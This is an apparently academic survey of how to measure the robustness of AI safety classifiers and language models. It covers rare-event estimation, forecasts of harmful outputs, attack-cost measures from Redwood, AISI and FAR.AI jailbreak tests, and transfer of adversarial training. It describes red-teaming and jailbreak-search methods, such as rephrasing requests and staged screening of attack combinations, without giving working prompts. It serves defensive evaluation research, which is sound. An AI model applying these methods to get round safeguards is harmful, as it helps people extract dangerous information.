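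*Low-probability estimation* avoids the labelling problem by using events that a program can recognise. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs make small language models output a particular next token. They measured the true probabilities by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested methods for estimating these probabilities, limiting each method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

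The methods that did best used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution, the probability of the event is

$$P_{x\sim p}(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{event}\}\right]$$

If the event happens in one in ten inputs from q, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times more likely under q than under p, the estimate is 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million. Wu and Hilton found a suitable q with a search method originally designed to attack chatbots. On the largest model, the average error of the resulting estimates was about as large as if every estimate had been nearly four times too low. Before measuring the error, however, they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

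Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, so it is at least as hard as finding attacks. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower such an estimate amounts to adversarial training. They were more interested in methods that need no example of the failure. One such method records the model's internal activity on n inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines the parts in every possible way. This produces n² artificial records, so roughly 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true, and it was less accurate than importance sampling.

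*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applied multilevel splitting to the same models' internal activity, which can change gradually, unlike text. Importance sampling often estimated exactly zero for the rarest events because it never found one. The recombination method tended to overestimate them. Splitting was closer on average but more scattered, and some of its estimates were far too low because it relies on a simplified description of the model's activity. When the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. A heavy penalty for underestimates favoured recombination, which somebody checking for catastrophic failures would probably prefer because it errs on the high side.

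Another approach uses a network's weights to calculate how the distribution of its activity changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe such a method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Using as much computation as plain sampling would need for 5,695 inputs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. If it worked for a safety classifier, developers could train against a failure that nobody had seen. So far it works well only for untrained networks with random weights.

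All of these experiments used small networks and simple events. Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and a developer worried about one particular token could block it. *Injury* can't be defined by a single token, so the methods would need a reliable automatic judge of injury before they could replace Redwood's labellers.

### Forecasting from near misses

Developers can also learn from failures that almost happened. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that it refuses today may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) called this chance the elicitation probability. They used the highest values in a small test to predict the highest value among many more questions.

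To do this, they converted each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the share S of questions that score above ψ follows a simple pattern when ψ is high:

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it. The top score among n questions should be close to the level that only one question in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives the forecast

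$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

where a is negative, so the forecast rises with n.

They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, written by a language model. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the chance of any harmful answer.

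The same idea could work for Redwood's filtered story writer. Its classifier always gives a text the same score, but the generator's completions vary, so each prompt has its own failure probability, which is f(x)/a(x) in the weighted estimator. A few prompts with unusually high failure probabilities could give early warning of failures that a test with one completion per prompt would miss.

Measuring each question's risk by repeated sampling takes many samples, though. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make it more likely to give harmful answers, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20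 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and assumes that another model can judge which answers are harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also estimates the probabilities of unusual texts, but its experiments measure how readable a small model's stories are.

Angell and colleagues' results also show how misleading a single answer can be. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions.

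Jones and colleagues made forecasts for a larger number of questions than the test contained, but they assumed that the questions in use would come from the same source as those in the test. They noted that real attackers may change their requests in response to the model's answers, but they did not test this.

### Why a low average does not stop an attacker

A failure rate is an average over some distribution of texts, and an attacker doesn't have to draw from it. Let p(x) be the probability of a text in ordinary use, q(x) its probability when attackers are at work, and F_p and F_q the failure rates in the two cases. If attackers make no text more than K times as likely as before, then

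$$F_q = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure on } x\} \;\le\; K F_p$$

The bound is reassuring when use changes only slightly. If the final classifier's true failure rate is 2.2 in 100,000 outputs and no text becomes more than ten times as common, it will fail on at most 22 in 100,000. But an attacker who can submit any text can repeat, as often as they like, a sentence that ordinary users would never write. Once K exceeds about 45,000, the bound is above 100% and therefore useless. Redwood's contractors, who could write whatever they wanted, needed less than half an hour per failure to find failures in the final classifier with the rewriting tool.

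Better estimates of the average would not change this. Webb and colleagues acknowledged that their method suits failures that happen by chance and may not be appropriate against an effective adversary. The method treats any probability below a chosen minimum as zero, but an attacker may find the failures it ignores. Even an input with a probability of exactly zero under the test distribution can cause a failure if someone types it in.

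Even ordinary rewording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmful questions in 25 ordinary ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most effective rephrasing. A developer who tested only the original wording would have estimated its risk accurately but missed the much higher risk from the rephrasing.

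Wu and Hilton suggest connecting averages with worst cases by testing on a distribution so broad that every possible input has at least some small probability. If a developer could show that the total probability of failure was lower than the probability of the least likely input, no input could cause a failure. However, that threshold is extremely low. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens, so the least likely must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴ or less. The rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments had a probability of about 10⁻⁹.

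## Attack cost: how long it takes to find a failure

Redwood's test on ordinary text could not show whether adversarial training had helped, because each of the four classifiers missed only two or three injuries. But contractors who searched for mistakes usually found one within an hour. Timing these searches gives much more data for comparing classifiers, and the search time is closer to what a developer wants to know when people are trying to fool the system.

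Attack cost is the time, money or number of queries an attacker spends per successful attack. Ziegler and colleagues used the simplest estimator. If attackers spend a total time T on a classifier and n of their attacks succeed, the average time per success is

$$\hat{m} = \frac{T}{n}$$

T has to include the time spent on failed attempts. Suppose four people each have ten hours to attack a classifier. One succeeds after two hours and stops, and the other three use all ten hours and find nothing. Counting only the successful search gives an attack cost of two hours, which makes the classifier look weak. But the group spent 32 hours in total to find one failure, so the attack cost is 32 hours.

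### Two weeks of attacks on four classifiers

For the main comparison, Redwood's contractors used the rewriting tool. They started from injurious snippets that the classifiers had not trained on, and had to push the score below the filter's strict threshold of about 0.002. The software rescaled the scores so that this target appeared as 5%, as it had when the contractors were producing training data.

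If the best attackers happen to get the weakest classifier, the comparison will make it look even weaker than it is. Ziegler and colleagues therefore put the classifiers in a random order for each contractor and switched to the next one every day. They collected 14 days of data so that each contractor would face every classifier on at least three days. The contractors didn't know which classifier they were attacking.

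The team also gave each classifier about the same amount of attacking time, rather than collecting the same number of attacks on each. It thought that equalizing the number of attacks could bias the result, because some contractors might be unusually good against one particular classifier.

Contractors clocked in before starting, and the web page clocked them out after five minutes of inactivity. Other contractors then labelled the 1,584 submitted snippets and confirmed an injury in 84% of them. Only the confirmed snippets counted as successes.

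A smaller experiment measured how long contractors took without the tool. The table gives the average minutes per success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) | 2.2 times (1.5 to 3.5) |
| With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) | 2 times |

When attackers used the tool, the time per success rose with each classifier in the series. The intervals for the baseline and the final classifier don't overlap in either row, which is much stronger evidence of improvement than the test on ordinary text gave.

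The figures without the tool are less precise. If successes arrive at a constant rate, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√n. An interval from 31 to 67 minutes is what one would expect from about 25 successes, while an interval from 24 to 29 would take about 400. (These are rough calculations from the published intervals.)

The same table shows that the tool made contractors about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final classifier. Redwood Research later rounded this up to "twice as fast". That is too high for the baseline but possible for the final classifier, because the uncertainty in the 44-minute figure allows a speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.6 times. The contractors also reported that the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

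### What doubling the time achieves

Suppose an attacker finds failures at a constant rate, with an average of m minutes per success. The chance of finding at least one within t minutes is then

$$P(\text{success within } t) = 1 - e^{-t/m}$$

Applying this to Redwood's averages gives the following results for one contractor.

| Classifier and method | Minutes per success | Chance of a failure within an hour | Failures in an eight-hour day |
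|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with the tool | 13 | 99% | 37 |
| Baseline, without the tool | 20 | 95% | 24 |
| Final, with the tool | 26 | 90% | 18 |
| Final, without the tool | 44 | 74% | 11 |

Adversarial training cut the number of failures a contractor with the tool would find in a day from 37 to 18, which is a real improvement but still far from high-stakes reliability. The chance that such a contractor would work a whole day without beating the final classifier is about one in 100 million.

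For a day's work to have only a 5% chance of producing a failure, the average time to find one would have to rise from 26 minutes to about 156 hours. That is a 360-fold increase, or between eight and nine more doublings. Redwood's three rounds of adversarial training together produced one doubling. At that rate, reaching this level would take many more rounds, though later rounds might have done better or worse.

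### An older idea from computer security

Security researchers had already considered measuring a system by the effort needed to break it. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues started from the engineering practice of measuring reliability by the time between failures. They argued that time is usually the wrong unit for deliberate attacks, because a badly protected system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed using the attacker's effort instead, which can include money, time and skill, as well as practice on a different system, which the target's owner would never see.

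If E is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, the system's security is the function

$$R(e) = P(E > e)$$

This is the chance that the system survives an attack of effort e. The constant-rate model is a special case, with R(e) = e^(−e/m).

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that the rate would stay constant. A sensible attacker tries the most promising ideas first, so success becomes less likely as the search goes on. But the attacker also learns about the system from failed attempts, which makes success more likely. The two effects might roughly cancel out, and they suggested testing this by having "tame" attackers attack a real system.

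*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) reports data from experiments of this kind. It divides an attack into a learning phase, a standard phase in which attackers use familiar methods, and an innovative phase in which they invent new ones. In the standard phase, the times between breaches fitted the constant-rate model. Breaches seemed much less likely in the other two phases.

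This gives the model some support, though the attackers in one such experiment, described in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), were undergraduates. It also suggests a problem with using the model to predict how well a stronger classifier would resist attack. Once a developer has blocked all the familiar methods, attackers have to find new ones, and a rate measured while the familiar methods still worked no longer applies.

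Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability. This measure is stricter than Redwood's, which averages over the contractors who worked on the project. If one person somewhere can beat the classifier in five minutes, the cost to break is five minutes of that person's time.

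Schechter proposed using rewards to measure the cost of breaking a product. If a company offers $5,000 for a way to break a competitor's product and somebody claims it, breaking that product costs at most $5,000. For its own product, the company can offer $5,000 for every new vulnerability and fix each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that breaking the product costs at least $5,000, because anyone who could do it for less would have taken the reward.

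A system's cost to break is only useful when compared with what the attacker stands to gain. In Schechter's example, a system that costs $1,000 to break is safe enough to protect $100, as long as the attacker can't reuse the method for ten or more thefts. This condition often doesn't hold for AI safeguards, because someone who finds a working method can try it on many requests or share it with others.

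### What the average depends on

Attack cost depends on the attackers as well as the classifier. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) models the expected time to break into an industrial control system as a function of the attacker's skill and the known vulnerabilities. Redwood's contractors had weeks of practice and a purpose-built tool, so a beginner would probably have needed much longer, though a more skilled attacker might have needed less time.

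Attackers' pay also matters, because it affects who does the work and how hard they try, and because it is needed to convert attack time into a dollar cost. At a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour, 26 minutes of attacking costs $13. Ziegler and colleagues couldn't calculate this cost for their own project because another company had hired the labellers and the team didn't know what they earned.

The definition of success can change the result even more. Redwood's test labellers accepted many borderline injuries. If only one in ten of the confirmed attacks met a stricter definition, and the contractors worked as before, the time to find a failure would rise from 26 minutes to over four hours with no change to the classifier. In practice, the contractors would probably adjust to the new rule. One researcher at Redwood took about an hour to write an attack that described an unambiguous death,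 and Redwood Research later reported another that took about 40 minutes.

Lowering the threshold would also make attackers take longer to find a failure, even without new training. Redwood's comparison is fair in this respect because the team set all four thresholds by the same standard of story quality.

An average also mixes the time spent finding a new tactic with the time spent reusing it, and many of Redwood's contractors reused theirs. Suppose an attacker needs five hours to discover a tactic, then uses it 20 times at ten minutes each. That makes 500 minutes for 20 successes, or 25 minutes per success, close to Redwood's figure for the final classifier. If the developer retrained the classifier to catch this tactic, the attacker might need another five hours to find the next one. The same average could describe an attacker who needs a new idea every 25 minutes, and that classifier would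 be much harder to repair. Littlewood and colleagues also expected reuse to make breaches come in clusters, and their model counts only the first breach from each vulnerability.

Finally, attackers may find nothing. T/n is then undefined, but under the constant-rate model the rule of three still gives a lower limit of about T/3 for the average time per success. For example, thirty hours without a success suggest an average of at least ten hours for those attackers. Littlewood and colleagues also allowed that some systems might survive any amount of effort. For such a system, R(e) levels off above zero and there is no meaningful average.

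### Expert hours against frontier models

The best-known recent figures for how long it takes to find a failure come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose staff test the safeguards of leading AI companies. They look for universal jailbreaks, which are attack strategies that work on most or all harmful requests in a domain. To count as successful, a jailbreak must extract forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

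AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For requests involving biological misuse, including weapons, an expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. The time rose about 40-fold, compared with a doubling in Redwood's experiment.

The two numbers measure different things, however. Redwood's four classifiers differed mainly in the attacks they had trained on. AISI compared two complete systems, each with its own model and safeguards. By the time of AISI's second test, several companies had added monitoring and new safety training and were fixing jailbreaks more quickly. AISI's comparison therefore can't show how much any one of these changes contributed to the difference between the two systems, or whether adversarial training contributed at all.

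The ten minutes also exclude most of the work behind the attack. AISI's expert used a publicly known vulnerability against the earlier system, so somebody else had already spent the time finding it. The later system required a new attack. In Jonsson and Olovsson's terms, the first test took place in the standard phase and the second in the innovative phase. Seven hours is much more work for an attacker, but once somebody publishes the new attack, the next person may need only ten minutes again, unless the company has fixed the weakness.

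Each figure also appears to come from a single search, which would make the comparison imprecise. Under the constant-rate model, two equally secure systems would give times that differ by a factor of 42 or more only about 5% of the time, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to over 1,600. There is therefore good reason to think that the later system was harder to attack, but very little evidence of how much harder.

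In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric". For example, on one model the team needed about five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company can truthfully report that its safeguards have become much stronger while users can still easily get harmful answers on other subjects.

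More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Both the talk and the report attribute most of the improvement to companies' work on their defences.

AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then. Davies added that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. If the team had become more skilled by the time it tested the later system, the defences had improved more than the rise from ten minutes to seven hours suggests.

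### A price for a universal jailbreak

Expert time is scarce, and two experts may give different results for the same system. A tester can avoid both problems by preparing a fixed set of attacks and running all of them on every model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this for the safety organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, testing four leading models on five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber.

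The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program put together 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. To save money, the team tested them in stages:

1. Try each attack on eight harmful requests per subject, and keep it for that subject if it works on at least half of them.
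2. Try the survivors on 24 other requests, with the same pass mark.
3. Run the remaining attacks on all 72 requests for the subject, and call an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak with random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
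| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 figures come from the same estimator as Redwood's 26 minutes, but they count fees for using the model instead of working time. They exclude the cost of building the attack software, so they apply to an attacker who already has it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, warns that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are not market prices.

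Skill again made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The random attacks and the expert's did best on the same subjects, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses as the random search. The prices don't include the experience needed to choose good combinations.

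An average price also answers a slightly different question from the one a real attacker has, since an attacker may need only one universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore modelled somebody who tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and tests the survivors on a total of 103. That is enough to distinguish an attack that works 75% of the time from one that works 85% of the time. In slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

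$$C = p\,\big[8 + s(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{1}{u}\cdot r$$

Here p is the price of one attempt, s is the share of attacks that pass the quick check, and u is the share that pass both tests. The factor r raises the cost if the successful attacks are close copies of each other.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents, 10% of attacks pass the quick check, 1% pass both tests, and r is 1. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average, or $1.75. The attacker must test about 100 attacks, so the expected cost is $175. Without the quick check, every attack would take 103 attempts and the expected cost would be $1,030. The estimates for real models show a similar gap. For chemical threats, the estimated cost for Grok was $102 with the quick check and $719 without it. When the researchers varied these assumptions, the models stayed in the same order by cost, but the costs themselves changed a lot.

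The adjustment for close copies is debatable. An attacker who picks attacks at random from the set is just as likely to pick one of ten near-copies as one of ten unrelated attacks, so the copies don't increase the time to the first success. They matter more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix.

### What it means to find nothing

The $14,000 figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit, calculated with the rule of three. The same limit applies to biological threats on Grok and Gemini, where the random search also found nothing universal. The limit depends on how much searching Timm and colleagues did, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is more secure, or how much breaking them would cost.

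If none of 1,000 random attacks works, up to 0.3% of all such attacks might still work. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks that the search could have missed. This estimate assumes that the random sample represents all the combinations equally well, which is only approximately true.

The pass mark was also harder to reach than it looks, because the automatic judges that scored each attack missed 23.6% of the successes that people had confirmed in a validation sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only about 69% and would not count as universal. The judges rarely scored a failed attack as a success, so the counts are probably too low for the weaker models and may omit a few successes on the stronger ones.

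The largest omission from Timm and colleagues' test was adaptive attacks, in which a person or program changes each attempt based on the model's previous response. Some attacks included a follow-up message, but it was the same whatever the model had answered. The researchers acknowledged that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. They left these attacks out because a separate search against each model would have been too expensive at this scale. The announcement therefore calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

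### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks compares models fairly only until a developer trains on those attacks or similar ones. After that, the test no longer measures how the model would do against new attacks. An adaptive attacker adjusts to the developer's changes, so the result is more realistic, but it depends heavily on how long the attacker is willing to continue.

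*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports results for a model that scores documents for a search engine. An automated attack tried many small changes to a text and kept the most promising ones. Adversarial training seemed to have greatly reduced the attack's success rate when the attack had a small budget, but the reduction was much smaller when the budget allowed up to 16 times as many changes. The training had made attacks slower, and the small budget ran out before many of the slower attacks could succeed.

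A success rate therefore means little unless the effort behind it is known. A tester can plot success against effort, which gives Littlewood and colleagues' R(e) upside down. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) does this for language models and measures effort by the amount of computation an attack uses. Counting queries would treat a ready-made prompt as equal in effort to an attack that needs heavy calculation for every attempt. The computation needed to break a single model varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. Larger models took much more computation to attack with methods that require heavy calculation, but hardly more with ready-made prompts. Attackers could also save computation by developing an attack on a small model and then using it on a larger one, much as Littlewood and colleagues had described attackers practising on another system.

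Human attackers are harder to standardise than computation, but Redwood's experiment shows how to compare systems fairly while letting people adapt. Its contractors could change their approach after every score, and because each attacked all four classifiers in a random order, differences in skill largely cancelled out. A company could compare a new filter with its old one in the same way by keeping both running and randomly assigning experts to one or the other each day. AISI's two tests, by contrast, took place six months apart, so the attackers had time to improve before they faced the later system.

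## Transfer: does training against one attack protect against others?

Redwood's contractors took about twice as long to beat the final classifier as to beat the baseline, both with and without the rewriting tool. But the final classifier had trained on both kinds of attack, so this result doesn't show whether training on one kind protects against the other. Other attackers may also use methods that the developers never thought of.

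Researchers use "transfer" to mean that robustness carries over to texts unlike those used in training. The term covers four questions, each with its own test.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does a new classifier resist old attacks? | Replay attacks on earlier classifiers against the new one |
| Do new attacks also work on old classifiers? | Replay attacks on the new classifier against earlier ones |
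| Does training on one kind of attack help against another kind? | Leave one kind out of training, then test on it |
| Does training on attacks help on ordinary text? | Compare failure rates on in-distribution data |

The best result so far on ordinary text is that adversarial training mostly does no harm. Redwood's classifiers missed so few injuries in ordinary text that any improvement would have been hard to detect. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) mixed attacked and ordinary texts during adversarial training, and their classifiers' accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or rose.

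### How to read Redwood's grid

Ziegler and colleagues reused the snippets from their timed comparison to test old attacks on new classifiers and vice versa. Contractors had written each snippet to beat one of the four classifiers, which gave four sets of attacks. The team ran every classifier on every set and calculated the share of injuries it missed. The results form a four-by-four grid, with a row for each targeted classifier and a column for each tested one.

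The diagonal cells, where each classifier faces attacks aimed at itself, are all 100% because the tool accepted a snippet only if the targeted classifier had let it through.

The same selection makes it unfair to compare the targeted classifier with the others. Suppose two equally good classifiers each miss 100 of 1,000 injurious texts, including 60 that both miss. If an attacker collects the first classifier's 100 mistakes, the first misses all of them and the second misses only 60, so the second looks much better. If the attacker had collected the second classifier's mistakes, the first would look better.

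Comparing both directions removes this bias. Suppose instead that the baseline misses 100 of the 1,000 texts, the final classifier misses 50, and 40 texts fool both. The grid for these two hypothetical classifiers would be:

| | Missed by the baseline | Missed by the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the baseline | 100% | 40% |
| Attacks on the final classifier | 80% | 100% |

The 40% is half of the 80%, just as the final classifier's 50 mistakes are half of the baseline's 100. If B and F are the sets of texts that the baseline and the final classifier miss, then

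$$\frac{P(F\mid B)}{P(B\mid F)} = \frac{P(B\cap F)/P(B)}{P(B\cap F)/P(F)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(B)}$$

This holds exactly only if attackers choose from the same pool of texts for every classifier. Redwood's contractors adjusted their texts in response to each classifier's scores, so it is only a rough guide to the real grid.

In the real grid, classifiers with more adversarial training missed fewer of the attacks aimed at other classifiers. The final classifier resisted attacks aimed at its predecessors well, while attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on all three predecessors. Selection alone would affect both directions of transfer equally, so this difference is good evidence that the final classifier had fewer weaknesses.

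It still overstates how hard the final classifier was to beat, because the old attacks were fixed, while contractors could adapt to the classifier and needed only 26 minutes to beat it.

### Did training create new weaknesses?

Ziegler and colleagues inferred from the grid that the final classifier's failures were "largely preexisting". If training on attacks had created many new failures, contractors should have found many texts that fooled the final classifier but not the earlier ones.

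This inference is sound for the texts the contractors found, since later training did not create a mistake that the baseline also makes. But they may have found too few of the new mistakes. Although the daily rotation made the timing fair, it weakened the inference, because each contractor attacked all four classifiers and many reused their tactics. Someone who had found a trick that worked on the baseline would probably try it on the final classifier the next day, which would fill the final classifier's set with weaknesses it shared with the others.

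Another problem is that the test labellers counted many borderline snippets as injuries. All four classifiers are likely to pass a sentence that barely describes an injury, and a failure they all share is weak evidence about the effects of training.

Attacks on a hardened classifier may also transfer unusually well. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks developed against adversarially trained image classifiers worked on other models more often than attacks developed against ordinary classifiers. If the same is true of text, the attacks on Redwood's final classifier may have worked on its predecessors partly because they were stronger. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that defences trained towards similar robust behaviour share weaknesses, so even simple attacks transfer between them. However, it does not predict this effect for models that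 only detect attacks, and a safety classifier may be closer to those.

The test on ordinary text gives a little evidence, but the final classifier failed only twice there, which is far too few cases to settle the question. All four classifiers shared one of those failures, and the other, the doubtful remark about Logan, was new.

Redwood trained 25 classifiers at each stage and kept one. It could have run a better test by trying the attacks against the chosen final-stage classifier on the ones discarded at that stage. The discarded classifiers had the same training data, so they would share any weakness the data had created. If they missed clearly more of the attacks than the baseline did, that would be a sign of new weaknesses.

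### Replaying old attacks and searching for new ones

New attacks do not always work on older systems. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, made a similar grid for four generations of Google's Gemma language models. A program evolved a varied collection of attacks against each generation, then replayed it on the other three. The attacks got harmful answers from the model they had evolved against 12.3% to 33.7% of the time, depending on the generation, but from other generations, older or newer, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time.

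Attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% on Gemma 4. Attacks evolved against Gemma 4 itself succeeded 12.3% of the time. A tester who only replayed the old attacks would therefore conclude that Gemma 4 was 14 times as resistant as Gemma 3, when the real improvement was less than threefold. The replayed attacks did worse on Gemma 4 than undisguised requests, which succeeded 4.6% of the time, though the two tests used different mixes of requests.

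These figures come from three runs per model, and a language model judged which answers were harmful. A larger model confirmed 74% of the harmful verdicts that Mitra rechecked. The Gemma generations differ in size and design, while Redwood's classifiers shared a base model and most of their training data. This probably explains much of the difference in transfer between the two grids.

The guard in *DARWIN* trains continuously from one stage to the next, and its results were more like Redwood's. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, and later attackers did better against earlier guards. An attacker with 150 strategies beat the guard from the 50-strategy stage 84% of the time.

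*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The rules of Go decide who has won, so nobody needs to label the attacks. Most of the team had earlier helped train an opponent that beat a 2022 version of KataGo 97% of the time, although human amateurs can beat that opponent. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe from capture.

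KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of this attack to the training data. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further and raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. They also trained an attacker that won 91% of games with an unrelated attack that leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

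The team then ran nine rounds of its own. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped improving, and the attacker trained against the new KataGo until it won most games or reached a compute limit. Finally, the team played every attacker against every version of KataGo. The win rates on the diagonal of this grid are not guaranteed to be 100%, because they come from new games.

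Given a modest amount of time to search for moves, each version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers tended to beat all the earlier versions of KataGo. The attackers were no longer training on games from several rounds back, so their newer tactics seem to have transferred to the old versions, as in Redwood's grid.

Nine rounds of adversarial training did not make KataGo secure. The last attacker won 42% of games against the final version even when KataGo searched deeply, at 65,536 steps per move. Training this attacker took 26% as much compute as training KataGo. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move, and training it took less than 5% of KataGo's training compute. The defence did make attacks harder, since this second attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps.

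Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. People find the differences subtle and each variation about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one variation did not transfer well to the next. Changing the type of neural network did not solve the problem either. A new Go program based on a vision transformer lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it, and the original attacker also beat it occasionally.

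Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggested looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a system could train on many more of them.

### From one kind of attack to another

To study transfer between kinds of attack, Howe and colleagues turned language models of many sizes into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging harmlessness. They adversarially trained models from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 7 billion).

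The researchers' main attack, GCG, uses the classifier's gradients to find a short string of tokens that changes its verdict when added to a text. In each round of training, they used GCG to attack 200 new texts, then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples drawn from past attacks and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, after which the researchers changed the attack.

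| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | GCG with twice as many search steps | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Protection carried over at every size |
| Random strings | GCG | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models; larger ones gained less |
| GCG string at the end | GCG string near the end | Large models kept most of the protection; small ones often kept less |
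| GCG string at the end | GCG string at the start | No size was reliably protected |

Moving the string to the start of the text defeated the protection, even though the search method was the same. The researchers ran that test only once per model because it was resource-intensive. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume protection against an attack just because it resembles one used in training.

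Recent tests of detectors for language models have given very different results. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) uses the same type of model as Redwood's classifier to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to insert unwanted instructions into the text that a language model reads. The detector scored 100% when the researchers split their data at random, but its accuracy fell to 75.5% when they withheld three types of attack from training. The random split was too easy because the test prompts used the same templates as the training prompts.

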